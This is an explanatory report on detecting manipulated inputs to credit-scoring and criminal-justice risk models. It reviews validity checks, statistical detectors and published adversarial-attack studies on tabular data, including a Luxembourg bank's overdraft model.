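# Anomaly detection on model inputs in lending and criminal justice

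## What is being detected, and why in lending and criminal justice

Anomaly detection is a family of methods that find inputs that do not look normal. A detector measures how far each input departs from a chosen definition of normal and flags those past a threshold for someone to check. In lending and criminal justice, the inputs are records about people, such as a loan application, a defendant's criminal history or a questionnaire that a probation officer has filled in. A model turns the record into a score that affects whether a person gets a loan, waits for trial at home or leaves prison early, so some people have a reason to tamper with the record. An adversarial input is a record that someone has deliberately altered or chosen to make a model give an answer it should not give.

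### How a score enters the decision

A lender uses a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. The model combines what the applicant states, such as income and the purpose of the loan, with the applicant's file from a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment histories). The lender then compares the estimated probability of repayment with a cut-off. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues trained three such models on 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with private investors. Borrowers had repaid about four in five of the loans. When comparing a borrower who repaid with one who did not, each model gave the borrower who repaid a higher probability of repayment about nine times in ten.

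Niewzwaag and colleagues describe such models as increasingly central to lending of this kind. They cite a Federal Reserve estimate that roughly 11% of US adults have no credit file or no score. Lenders can therefore score nearly nine in ten adults, though the estimate does not measure how many lenders use these models.

In criminal justice, the model is usually called a risk assessment instrument. According to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), the simplest instruments add up points for a few factors, while others use regression or machine learning. Preset thresholds then convert the score into a category such as low, moderate or high risk. The Public Safety Assessment is widely used at the bail stage. According to Chohlas-Wood's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, it combines a defendant's age and history of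 misconduct with other factors into three scores: the risk of a new conviction, of a new violent conviction, and of failing to appear in court. A separate framework converts the scores into recommended release conditions, which the judge may disregard. At sentencing, a judge with discretion can weigh the estimated chance of reoffending. Scores later inform how closely officers supervise someone on probation or parole, the conditions of release, and who is eligible to earn an earlier release.

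These instruments are now in common use. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, call risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of AI in the field, but warn that comprehensive adoption figures do not exist. The Department of Justice concluded from the available data that every state appears to use some form of risk assessment. *Where are PRAI being used*, an older count of pretrial tools only, found 11 entire states and 178 other counties using one of a handful of common national instruments. The federal government's 2025 inventory includes a tool that predicts misconduct among new prisoners and another, PATTERN, that predicts reoffending, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Michigan plans to start a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026 that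 will sort prisoners into five security levels, according to the Russian-language report *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026). The state expects predictions of violence to improve by about 30% but has not explained where that figure comes from.

Formally, nearly all of this is advice to a human. Warren and colleagues add that the advice often shapes the outcome anyway, and sometimes it becomes a rule. In Louisiana, the TIGER score rated Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and had no disciplinary violations, as a moderate risk. He lost his eligibility for parole because of it, according to a 2025 ProPublica investigation summarised in bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*.

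### Who has a motive to tamper

The person being scored is the obvious candidate for manipulating a model's inputs, but can change only some fields in the record, known as mutable features. Niewzwaag and colleagues counted six in the Lending Club data: annual income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance owing on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of the credit limit in use, the stated purpose of the loan, and the postcode. They then used an algorithm to alter those fields so that likely defaulters would look like good payers. Changing these six fields alone was enough to reduce the simplest model's predicted defaults by about 7%, from about 17,232 to 15,947. This probably overstates what a lone applicant could achieve by guesswork, because the algorithm, unlike an applicant, had access to the model's internal workings and could shift each numerical field by up to a tenth of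 its scaled range, which is a large change for something like income.

A defendant can influence fewer inputs, because nothing they say will change a conviction already on file. But some risk assessment instruments also use housing, employment or family relationships, and the interviewer often has only the defendant's word for these.

Intermediaries are in some ways better placed than applicants to manipulate a model's inputs. A mortgage broker who earns a commission on each completed loan gains from every approval and has seen which applications get through, experience that someone who borrows twice in a lifetime rarely gets. The broker can become what security researchers call an adaptive attacker, someone who knows of the detector and shapes inputs to pass it.

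The official who fills in the record may also want a particular score. A loan officer with a monthly target may want a higher one, and a probation officer may want a higher or lower one. The motive need not be corrupt, since an officer who thinks the instrument has misjudged a client can adjust a subjective answer until the result matches their own judgment. The Department of Justice gives the quality of someone's relationship with their family as an example of a subjective input, and notes that there has been little study of how consistently practitioners score such inputs. Without knowing how much scores normally vary, it is hard to tell a deliberately adjusted answer from an ordinary disagreement between two officers.

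The model's owner is a different case, because the owner's motive to deceive arises during an audit. An auditor may send the model queries, which are single inputs that it answers, to find out whether it treats groups of people differently. An owner who can recognise those queries can answer them from a more presentable model than the one in daily use. The auditor therefore needs a detector that checks the answers, or the pairs of queries and answers. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Distill-and-Compare* that commercial owners often refuse unrestricted queries. They audited the commercial recidivism score COMPAS without sending any, using scores that journalists had obtained from a Florida county through a public records request.

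### One odd record, four explanations

Suppose a borrower applied in March with 90% of her credit limit in use, and applies again in June with 10%. A detector that compares the two records will flag the change as unusual. She may have falsified the figure, or a clerk may have dropped a digit. She may have received an inheritance, which is rare but honest. Or she may have spent three months paying down her cards because she had read that this would raise her score. The field contains the same number in all four cases, so a detector that uses only that field must treat them alike.

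Clerical errors are common enough to appear constantly in a detector's inputs. In the Lending Club data, the median income is $64,000 and the highest is $8,706,582. The average debt ratio is about 17% and the highest is 9,999, which looks more like a placeholder than a real ratio. The Department of Justice warns that criminal records can also be misleading or incomplete because agencies collect and categorise data differently. A conviction could be missing from a file because of tampering or because a county never sent its paperwork.

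When a person is unusual but honest, the record contains nothing to correct. In the COMPAS data that Tan and colleagues used, 0.5% of the people were over 70 and 3% were between 18 and 20. The researchers found that the score and the actual outcomes diverged at both ends of the age range, and suggested that thin data there may be part of the reason. Most detectors would flag Alexander's record. The flag would not be evidence that anyone had lied, but it would be useful in a sense, because a person ought to look at a case like his before the score keeps him from getting a hearing.

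People who honestly improve their scores are the hardest to distinguish from people who cheat, because both act deliberately to get a better score, and the record alone does not show the difference. Paying off debt improves the score and also makes the borrower more likely to repay, which is what the score is supposed to measure, whereas reporting a false income improves only the score. Justice agencies want people to reduce their actual risk, and some instruments include factors such as drug treatment or time since the last infraction so that a person's risk level can fall. A detector that treats every sudden improvement as suspect would penalise the people whom the programmes are helping. Some cases are ambiguous, such as a borrower who pays off a card the week before the bureau records the balance and runs it up again the week after.

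Detectors could help to locate the source of an anomaly and to tell a harmless nuisance from a hazard, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists this as open work. In lending and criminal justice, whoever reviews the flagged file does most of that work.

### Four meanings of normality

What a detector flags depends on what its designer took as normal, and there are four quite different candidates.

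A record can be normal in the sense of being *possible*, meaning that it satisfies validity constraints, which are rules that hold for every real record. For instance, a debt ratio equals monthly repayments divided by monthly income. An applicant who repays $900 a month out of $3,000 has a ratio of 0.30. If he changes the income to $4,000 but leaves the ratio at 0.30, the record is impossible, since 900 divided by 4,000 is 0.225. Recidivism records have similar rules. For example, nobody has more violent convictions than total convictions, or was older at first arrest than they are today. Checking these rules needs no statistics and gives a yes or no answer, but it misses a liar who changes both fields to match. In the Lending Club experiment, the restrictions that Niewzwaag and colleagues describe limit which fields the algorithm may change but do not tie the ratio to the income, so a rule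 check might have caught some of the altered records.

A record can also be normal because it is *common*. The detector's designer fits a probability density p(x) to past records, which measures how densely real records cluster around a given point x, and the detector passes a record when p(x) is above a threshold. Few past records resemble that of an applicant with an income of $8.7 million who wants a $10,000 loan, or that of a 74-year-old defendant, so both get a low p(x). This method flags unusual people of every kind, including honest ones, but it is bad at catching a forger who chooses plausible values. Most borrowers repay, so a good borrower's record is also a common one. Someone who earns $30,000 and reports $64,000 has made their record more typical, and p(x) may well go up.

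The third meaning is *consistency*. The detector passes a record when P(y|x), the probability of one part of the record, y, given the rest, x, is above a threshold. A value that is ordinary in itself but unlikely given the rest of the record is a conditional anomaly. A quarter of Lending Club borrowers stated an income of $90,000 or more, but that income would be surprising for a part-time cashier. In a recidivism record, zero missed court dates is a common entry, but it is strange for a man with twelve past cases and three warrants for failing to appear. The model's own score can also serve as y, which makes this version useful to an auditor.

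Consistency and commonness can rank the same two people in opposite order. The joint probability of a whole record is P(y|x) multiplied by p(x), treating x for simplicity as a group with a known share of the population. Say that over-70s make up 0.5% of defendants and that 90% of them have no recent arrest. An over-70 with no recent arrest then has a joint probability of 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. Now take a group that makes up 40% of defendants, and an entry that only 2% of the group have: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Going by how common the whole record is, the pensioner is the stranger of the two. Going by consistency, the pensioner is typical of his age and the other record is the one to look into. (Apart from the 0.5%, the numbers are invented.)

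Finally, a record can be normal because of *where it came from*. An income figure from the tax office or an employer's payroll counts as normal, while one the applicant typed counts as unconfirmed until somebody checks it. The Lending Club data records each loan's verification status. In a recidivism case, the trusted source for a list of convictions is the court's own database, rather than the defendant's account or an officer's note. Unlike the other tests, this one can catch a lie that is possible, common and consistent. But it costs money and time, and the trusted source can still be wrong, for example if the court's database is missing a conviction.

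### Setting the threshold

Rules about which records are possible need no threshold. Density and consistency checks do, and it is usually set using records that everyone accepts as honest. The detector gives each record x a score s(x), with higher scores meaning more normal. An analyst might compute s(x) for 10,000 known honest records, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and choose a small percentage, such as 1%. The 100th-lowest score then becomes the threshold τ, and the detector flags any new record with s(x) below τ.

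Two numbers describe how well this works:

- The false-alarm rate is the number of honest records flagged, divided by the number of all honest records.
- The detection rate is the number of manipulated records flagged, divided by the number of all manipulated records.

The percentile sets the false alarm rate. With a 1% threshold, the detector should flag about 1% of future honest records, provided they resemble the old ones. In a recession, for example, many incomes fall at once, and alarms rise without any increase in lying. The reference records may also include manipulated ones that nobody noticed, in which case the detector has learned to accept some of what it was meant to catch.

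Even when the 1% false-alarm rate holds, it is an average over everyone and can hide large differences between groups. If over-70s are 0.5% of honest records, a detector could flag every one of them and still meet its 1% target. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore calculate the false-alarm rate for each group as well as overall. A 1% rate would also mean flagging nearly 4,000 honest borrowers in a file the size of the Lending Club data.

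The percentile does not set the detection rate. Measuring that rate requires examples of manipulation, and confirmed real ones are scarce, so researchers mostly make their own. The result then holds for the kind of manipulation they made. Niewzwaag and colleagues found a similar problem with models they had retrained to resist attack. The retraining worked well against the attack it targeted and its close relatives, but poorly against a cruder kind that pushes values to their extremes. There is no obvious reason to expect detectors to do better. Raising the threshold catches more manipulated records but flags more honest ones. The detector's precision, the share of flagged records that are manipulated, also depends on how common manipulation is.

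### What makes these two fields difficult

A single changed decision matters a great deal to the person concerned. Loans in the Lending Club data run up to $40,000, and a bail decision may mean months in jail. Both kinds of decision rest on cut-offs, so a person close to the line may need only a point or two to change the outcome, and a change that small gives a detector very little to find.

Detectors in criminal justice also have few fields to check. The Department of Justice reports that some instruments have over 100 inputs and others fewer than ten, with a long-term trend towards fewer. Chohlas-Wood describes a checklist with just two, the defendant's age and the number of past failures to appear. In a simulation, judges who followed it would have detained 30% fewer people with no rise in misconduct before trial. That is a strong argument for short checklists, but a consistency test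 on this one could only compare one field with the other. A short list drawn from official records also gives the defendant almost nothing to falsify, and a model that is hard to manipulate may be better than a detector that is good at noticing manipulation. Courts seem to be moving towards such models, since newer instruments rely on more objective factors. Online lenders have moved in the other direction. Their borrowers often have short credit histories, so they use a wider range of information, some of it self-reported or hard to verify.

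Mistakes are slow to surface. Lending Club loans ran for 36 or 60 months, so years can pass before a false income leads to a default, and if the borrower repays, the loan's outcome never exposes the lie. The lender also never learns whether an honest applicant it turned away would have repaid. In criminal justice, the outcome is a poor guide to whether the record was true. The Department of Justice cites one state's evaluation in which only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible risk score were later arrested for a violent offence. When most people in the top group are not arrested for violence, one person's lack of an arrest doesn't show whether his file contains an error. Few jurisdictions were even monitoring whether their tools met their goals, The Appeal's *New data suggests risk assessment tools have little impact on pretrial incarceration* reports, based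 on interviews with officials at dozens of pretrial agencies.

Meanwhile, a false alarm affects someone who has done nothing wrong. At best it means a delay and a request for more documents, and at worst a refused loan or more time in a cell. Hendrycks and colleagues stress low false-alarm rates for the sake of the operators, who stop paying attention when too many alarms are false. In lending and criminal justice, the people flagged have more at stake than the operators. The law gives some of them rights to reasons and correction, but those rights can be hard to use. The Department of Justice notes that people subject to a risk assessment may not know that one was used or what inputs went into it, and may have no opportunity to correct a mistake. An honest person who could explain an unusual record may never learn that it was questioned.

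## A Luxembourg bank's overdraft model and the test of possible records

The simplest way to look for manipulated inputs is to check whether each record is possible, which takes only a list of rules and some arithmetic. A 2020 experiment on a working credit model gives a good idea of how useful this check is. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tried to fool the model that BGL BNP Paribas, a large bank in Luxembourg, was using to approve overdrafts.

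### How the bank decided on overdrafts

When a customer's payment is larger than their account balance, the bank has to decide whether to let the account go below zero. BGL BNP Paribas used a random forest for this decision, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, in this case 500, each up to eight levels deep. For every request, the bank drew on about a dozen sources to assemble a record of 46 fields, including the payment amount, the current balance and the customer's history.

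The model had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. The bank used 275,000 for training and 125,000 for testing. The model gave the right answer on about 80% of the test requests. For an approved request, the right answer depended on whether the customer repaid on time. For a rejected one, the bank used the customer's later transactions to work out whether they would have repaid.

If the model approved a request, the payment went through. If it recommended rejection, an employee reviewed the request and could overrule the model. The bank wanted to approve safe requests automatically and save its experts' time for the doubtful ones.

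The researchers imagined an attacker trying to get an overdraft that the model should refuse. This attacker could change 16 of the 46 fields. They could not change the other 30, for example because the bank set them itself or calculated them from a long account history.

### Checking a request by hand

A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from publishing the bank's real fields and rules, so they described stand-ins of similar complexity. Some of the validity constraints set bounds, such as an income above zero. Others restrict a field to permitted values, such as a risk level that must be a whole number from 1 to 10. The rest link fields arithmetically, like the one that fixes a debt ratio. The payment must also exceed the balance, since otherwise there is no overdraft to approve.

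Here is an invented request, with two altered versions of it:

| Field | Rule | True record | Careless alteration | Careful alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Set by the account | €400 | €400 | €400 |
| Payment | More than the balance | €2,600 | €2,600 | €2,600 |
| Monthly income | Above zero | €3,200 | €3,350 | €4,000 |
| Monthly repayments | Zero or more | €1,280 | €1,280 | €1,280 |
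| Debt ratio | Repayments ÷ income | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Risk level | Whole number from 1 to 10, set by the bank | 7 | 6.4 | 7 |

The true record passes. The payment is larger than the balance, 1,280 divided by 3,200 is 0.40, and 7 is a permitted risk level.

The careless alteration fails two checks. Dividing 1,280 by 3,350 gives 0.38 rather than 0.31, and no customer can have a risk level of 6.4. Either failure would be enough to stop the request. The attacker has also changed a field that belongs to the bank, which the bank could discover by comparing the record with its own copy.

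The careful alteration passes every rule, because 1,280 divided by 4,000 is indeed 0.32. The customer still earns €3,200.

Some links are more complicated than a ratio. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, found ten links between fields in the public Lending Club data, including the standard formula for a loan's monthly instalment:

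I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here L is the amount borrowed, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If someone lowers the loan to $9,500 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible, because the instalment should be $315.54.

Such a rule needs a small tolerance. A system that stores ratios to two decimal places will record 0.3821 as 0.38, so a check for exact equality would flag nearly everybody.

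### Three attacks and no possible records

Ghamizi and colleagues began with three standard attacks, algorithms that alter an input until the model's answer changes. The Papernot attack works on decision trees, and the researchers extended it to the whole forest. The other two, PGD and CW2, work only on models such as neural networks, so they trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked the imitation.

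| Attack | Changed the answer | Changed the answer and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 74.86% | 0% |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0% |

A plain validity check detected 100% of the records in all three attacks and would have stopped them before the model scored them. Without such a check, the figures in the middle column would be a serious problem for the bank.

The attacks failed because their designers had mostly worked with images. An image is still valid after a pixel is made slightly darker, but a record with a slightly lower debt ratio is invalid unless the income or the repayments change too. Smaller changes didn't help, since PGD moved records only about a hundredth as far from the originals as the Papernot attack did and still produced no valid ones.

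An attack that ignores the rules a record must follow can produce impossible records. Models usually receive a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the right option. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an attack designed for images to records of network traffic, and the attack put values as high as 247,739 in positions that should hold only 0 or 1.

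Ghamizi and colleagues also modified the Papernot attack to leave the bank's fields unchanged, stay within the bounds and update linked fields as it went. The modified attack produced a valid record from 0.20% of starting points and changed the model's answer from 25.85%, but never did both with the same record. This suggests that the rules, besides catching careless attacks, remove many of the easiest ways to change the answer.

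But the protection depends on how restrictive the rules are. Simonetto and colleagues tested the Papernot attack on a set of web addresses with 14 links between fields. In 8.5% of cases, it produced an address that fooled the model and was also valid, so a validity check would not have caught it.

### Requests that obeyed every rule

The researchers then built a search for records that both satisfied the rules and changed the model's answer. They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. For 8.45% of these, the search found at least one valid version that the model approved and that was worth more than 1,000 currency units. The share was 17.2% when smaller overdrafts were included. One rejected request could yield many versions, so the search produced more than 13,000 valid manipulated requests in total, and the bank verified many of them.

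A validity check by definition detects none of these requests. The same check's detection rate is therefore 100% or 0%, depending on whether the attacker took the rules into account.

The 8.45% is a share of the search's starting points. It does not measure how many frauds would succeed or how many of the bank's requests were fraudulent. The search also relied on unusually good access to the fields, the rules and the model's estimated probability for each version tried, whereas a customer learns only whether a payment went through. Running it on all 4,000 requests took about 24 days on the bank's server. An ordinary customer could not easily repeat the search, but an employee with access to the system might come much closer.

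The figure could also be too low. Ghamizi and colleagues ran the search once per starting point and acknowledge that more time might have produced more successes. The outcome also depends heavily on the 30 fields that stay fixed, so an attacker with access to several accounts could pick the most promising one rather than a random one.

The successful requests were also large. The researchers had set the search to look for big overdrafts, and the amounts rose close to the maximum the system allowed. Having an employee confirm very large approvals would probably have stopped many of these requests, although an attacker who knew of this policy could ask for less.

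### Few false alarms, but no test of the truth

A validity check raises few false alarms because the arithmetic link it tests holds for every correct record, however unusual the person. A density-based detector might well flag a 74-year-old with a very high income and no debts, but the record passes a validity check if its figures agree.

An honest customer's record can still fail the check if it contains an error. For example, a clerk who drops a digit from an income will trigger it. This false alarm is useful because the customer gains from having the mistake corrected before the model uses it. Timing is a more annoying problem. If a bank updates repayments on the first of the month and recalculates the debt ratio on the fifth, an honest customer's record can be impossible for four days. This is a real risk for a system that draws on a dozen sources.

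Bounds need more care than arithmetic links, because the largest possible value isn't always obvious. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues used the lowest and highest values in the training records as the bounds. A borrower who earns more than anyone in the training data would therefore fail the check, even though such an income is possible.

With enough data, honest borrowers should rarely fail the test. The chance that a new record exceeds the highest of n earlier values in a given field is at most 1 in n + 1, provided new borrowers resemble the old ones. The training set had about 915,000 loans, and the test had 94 bounds. Even if every breach came from a different person, about one honest borrower in 10,000 would fail. Inflation would raise that share over time, as incomes and loan sizes outgrow the old limits.

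A consistent lie still passes the test, as the careful alteration did. A customer can produce one by overstating their income, without any search. If the bank calculates the debt ratio itself, the customer doesn't need to work out a matching ratio, because the bank's software will compute it from the false income.

The check mostly catches people who alter a record after the bank has assembled it, such as an intruder or an employee editing the stored fields. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes this kind of defence. The attacker changes some fields without knowing which others the lender calculates internally, and a monitoring system notices the mismatch, quarantines the record and rejects it. A customer who lies on the original form is much more likely to pass the check, because the lender calculates the other fields from the false answers and the record is therefore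 consistent.

### Nobody reviewed the approvals

Bank employees reviewed requests, but only those the model had marked for rejection. An attacker wants an approval, so a successful attack avoids this review. Employees examine a manipulated request, and may notice something odd, only when the attack has failed.

Reviewing only the rejections made sense for its original purpose, because it helps good customers whom the model has wrongly refused and saves a great deal of work. But it does very little about manipulation, since a successful attack on the overdraft system never reached a human operator. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) nevertheless cites the overdraft study to support its argument that attackers have to keep their changes inconspicuous because human operators could catch them in manual checks.

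The bank later checked whether customers had repaid their approved overdrafts, but by then it had already lent the money. An unpaid overdraft also looks much the same whether the customer manipulated the request or lost a job. The model was wrong on about one in five test requests without manipulation, so a few extra bad approvals would be hard to notice.

One remedy would be to review a random sample of approvals. The system handled about 13,000 requests a month, so a 1% sample would mean at most about 130 reviews a month. That would catch roughly one manipulated approval in a hundred, which is poor protection, but it would give the bank some estimate of how common manipulation is. Reviews of rejections cannot provide that estimate because they leave out the attacks that worked.

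### Retraining, and a second model as a detector

Ghamizi and colleagues next tried to fix the model itself by retraining it on 4,000 of the valid manipulated requests, each labelled as a rejection. When they ran the same search from 4,000 new starting points, it never succeeded. At the old success rate, it would have succeeded from about 340 of them, so the improvement was not due to chance.

The paper concludes only that the system "becomes immune to our attack". The researchers tested the retrained model against the same search under similar conditions, but not against a different search or an attacker who knew about the retraining and adapted to it. The 4,000 training examples also came from only about 340 original requests, so many were probably close variants of one another.

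The researchers ran the retrained model alongside the original and suggested treating a request as probably manipulated if the original approved it but the retrained model rejected it. Unlike the bank's human review, this method checks approvals, and it can flag records that satisfy every rule.

The paper does not report how often the two models disagreed about honest requests, or how accurate the retrained model was on ordinary ones. If the retrained model rejected 2% of the honest requests that the original approved, the bank could have up to 270 false alarms a month to review.

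### What has changed since 2020

The same group has since run tests on public data, which others can repeat, and the results were less reassuring. On the Lending Club loans, standard attacks again failed to produce any valid records. A new search that accounted for the rules succeeded from 41.51% of starting points against a random forest and from 97.48% against a neural network. These rates are not directly comparable with the bank's 8.45% because the data, the search and the definition of success all differ.

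Retraining no longer looks like a dependable defense. In the 2021 experiments, it reduced the search's success rate against the random forest from 41.51% to 3.90%, but against the neural network only from 97.48% to 85.20%. The test was deliberately harsh, because the attacker could make changes four times as large as those in the retraining examples, but a real attacker would have no reason to stay within the defender's limits either.

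Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules. They gave each record extra yes-or-no fields, each showing whether exactly one of two chosen fields was above its average, and required a manipulated record to keep these fields correct. This alone reduced the search's success rate against the random forest to 19.73%, and adding retraining reduced it to 0.77%. Against the neural network, the search still succeeded about 77% of the time with both defences in place. The extra fields make a valid manipulation harder to find, but they are no better than the original rules at detecting false values that are consistent with each other.

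In 2024, the group tested five designs of neural network on the same loans, using a stronger attack. The percentages below show how many of the loans that deserved rejection each model did reject, before and after retraining:

| Model | No attack, before → after | Under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
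| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

Retraining worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN, did little for VIME, and badly damaged the other two models. After retraining, TabNet rejected no bad loans, even when nobody was attacking it. A bank that retrained its model and measured only how often attacks succeeded could miss this damage, so the lack of an accuracy figure in the overdraft study matters.

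Attackers may also need less inside knowledge of the rules than they did in 2020, when experts had to write them down. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that learns the rules from example records and then adjusts its changes to fit them. It produced valid manipulated records more often than the Luxembourg group's 2021 methods, and with smaller changes. A lender could use the same technique to find rules for its own validity check, but it would have to confirm that each rule was real, because a pattern that happens to hold in past records may not hold for the next honest applicant.

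Researchers now broadly accept that tests of a financial model should respect the rules that valid records follow. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for financial risk models, does not count rule-breaking alterations as realistic attacks because they "correspond to invalid financial records". This matters when choosing a model, because in *TabularBench*, which covers more than 200 models, Simonetto and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained model's resistance to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict its resistance to attacks that obeyed them.

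Not every new study follows this practice. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines a newer type of model, which classifies a record by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at the same time. The paper recommends enforcing the rules before making claims about such models in real use. But its own tests, on network traffic, let the attacker change every field, so its success rates don't show a lender how many of the altered records would have passed a simple validity check.

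## Statistical detectors tested on tabular records

If an applicant lies consistently, the record passes every validity check. To catch the lie, a lender has to compare the record with other people's records and measure how unusual it is. Researchers have several standard ways of doing this and have tested some of them on manipulated tables, though mostly on tables unrelated to loans.

### How a detector scores a row

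Each row is one person's record, with one number or category per field. All three methods below give higher scores to more unusual rows, so the detector flags rows that score above the threshold.

The nearest-neighbour method is the easiest to picture. The detector calculates the distance from the new row x to every trusted row z:

d(x, z) = √((x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + …)

The score is the average of the few smallest distances, so a row with close neighbours gets a low score and an isolated row gets a high one. The fields need a common scale first, or income in dollars will dominate the distances. A careless choice of scale can also make the detector miss anomalies. If a designer divided the Lending Club incomes by the highest figure in the file, $8.7 million, the gap between $30,000 and $64,000 would shrink to 0.004, and doubling an income would hardly affect the distances.

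An isolation forest measures how easy a row is to separate from the others. The algorithm picks a field at random, makes a random cut between its lowest and highest values, and discards the rows on the other side of the cut. It repeats this until the row is alone. Unusual rows tend to need fewer cuts than rows with many similar neighbors. The algorithm averages the number of cuts over many trees built this way, and the usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the row's average and c is the expected average for the sample size. For 256 rows, c is about 10.2, so a row that averages four cuts scores 0.76 and one that averages twelve scores 0.44.

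An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row into a few numbers, then tries to rebuild the row from them. Its designer trains it on honest rows, so it learns to rebuild their common combinations of values. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt fields. If the network rebuilds (0.30, 0.80) as (0.35, 0.45), the error is (0.05² + 0.35²) ÷ 2 = 0.0625. If honest rows have errors of around 0.01, these two values are an unusual combination. Most of the error is in the second field, but the false value could be in the first.

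### Ordinary among applicants, odd among the approved

All three methods compare the row with a set of trusted rows, and the choice of that set matters a great deal. Here are ten invented past applicants, with their income and the share of their credit limit in use:

| Approved | Refused |
|---|---|
| $60,000, 20% | $30,000, 80% |
| $65,000, 30% | $35,000, 90% |
| $70,000, 25% | $40,000, 85% |
| $75,000, 35% | $45,000, 75% |
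| $80,000, 30% | $50,000, 80% |

Each person's score is the average distance to their two nearest neighbours, with $1,000 of income counted as equal to one percentage point of the credit limit. Everyone in the table scores either 9.1 or 11.2, so a threshold of 12 would pass them all.

A new applicant earns $40,000 but reports $48,000, and she is using 80% of her credit limit. The exaggeration is modest, but it happens to put her application in a range where the model makes errors, and the model approves her.

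Her nearest neighbours among all ten past applicants are 2.0 and 5.8 away, which gives her a score of 3.9 and makes her record the most ordinary in the table. Her nearest neighbours among the five approved applicants are 52.5 and 52.8 away, and the resulting score of 52.6 is far above the threshold. She looks like a typical refused applicant, which is suspicious only because the model approved her.

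An isolation forest gives the same result. If her record is among the five approved ones, the first random cut separates it from the rest 56% of the time. Among all ten, no single cut can separate it, because its value is neither the highest nor the lowest in either field.

In class-specific detection, the designer fits one detector to each class of honest records, here the approved and the refused, and scores a new record with the detector for the class the model assigns it. For an approved record x, the score depends on p(x | approved), which equals P(approved | x) × p(x) ÷ P(approved). This value is low if the model rarely approves people like x or if few people are like x. The method therefore combines the consistency and commonness tests, and it still penalises honest people who are merely rare. It also penalises honest borrowers who only just qualify, because they resemble those the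 lender refuses.

A more thorough forger can defeat it. If the applicant could make her record show $68,000 and 28%, her score would be 3.6 whether the detector compared her with everyone or only with the approved. (An auditor can turn the comparison round and look for answers that are unusual for similar records, which is the idea behind a method called KNN-CAD.)

### Results on Twitter users, patients and video streams

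Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, proposed class-specific detection for tabular data and tested it with isolation forests and autoencoders. They introduce the problem with the example of a loan applicant who inflates his income, but none of their data came from lending. Their datasets covered 4,971 Twitter users whom annotators had labelled as hateful or not, 83,978 intensive care patients who had survived or died, and 54,825 video broadcasts in high or low resolution.

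The researchers ran seven attacks on four kinds of model. Two of the attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, query the model many times and adjust the record based on its outputs. The other five prepare the record using a stand-in model and query the real model once. One of these five changes randomly selected fields, and the other four change the fields that seem to matter most.

The researchers set the autoencoder's threshold at two standard deviations above the average error for honest records in a class. They then set the isolation forest to give the same false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of successful manipulations that each detector flagged.

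| Data and false-alarm rates for the two classes | Attack | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users (0.73%, 4.99%) | Boundary | 100% | 50% |
| | HopSkipJump | About 50% or less | About 50% or less |
| | Single query, random fields | 14–29% | 20–40% |
| | Single query, important fields | 0–20% | 0–25% |
| Patients (3.06%, 3.58%) | Boundary | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| | HopSkipJump | 20–30% | Rarely over 15% |
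| | Single query, random fields | 50–65% | Low |
| | Single query, important fields | Under 30% | Under 30% |
| Video (0.07%, 1.45%) | Boundary | At most 20–25% | Lower |
| | HopSkipJump | Slightly under Boundary | Lower |
| | Single query, all five | Near 0% | Near 0% |

On the Twitter data, the two many-query attacks changed about 103 of the 115 fields, while the single-query attacks changed about seven. The detectors did best against the Boundary attack, which usually moved records further than the other attacks did on the Twitter and patient data. They missed most of the lightly edited records.

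A loan applicant who cheats is more like an attacker who changes only a few fields. Nobody can rewrite 103 fields of a credit file, and a lender would notice a customer who applied hundreds of times. On the Twitter data, the Boundary attack needed roughly 300 queries and HopSkipJump about 120,000. The video data had the fewest mutable fields, nine, and the weakest detection. That is only one dataset, but it suggests that detection may also be weak in lending, where Niewzwaag and colleagues counted six mutable fields.

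The single-query attacks needed a set of similar records as large as the one used to build the real model, which an ordinary applicant would not have. They also failed often. On the Twitter data, the version that picked fields at random fooled the models with between 3% and 14% of 182 records. The detection rates for that attack are therefore based on roughly 5 to 25 records per model, and a few more or fewer flags would change them a lot.

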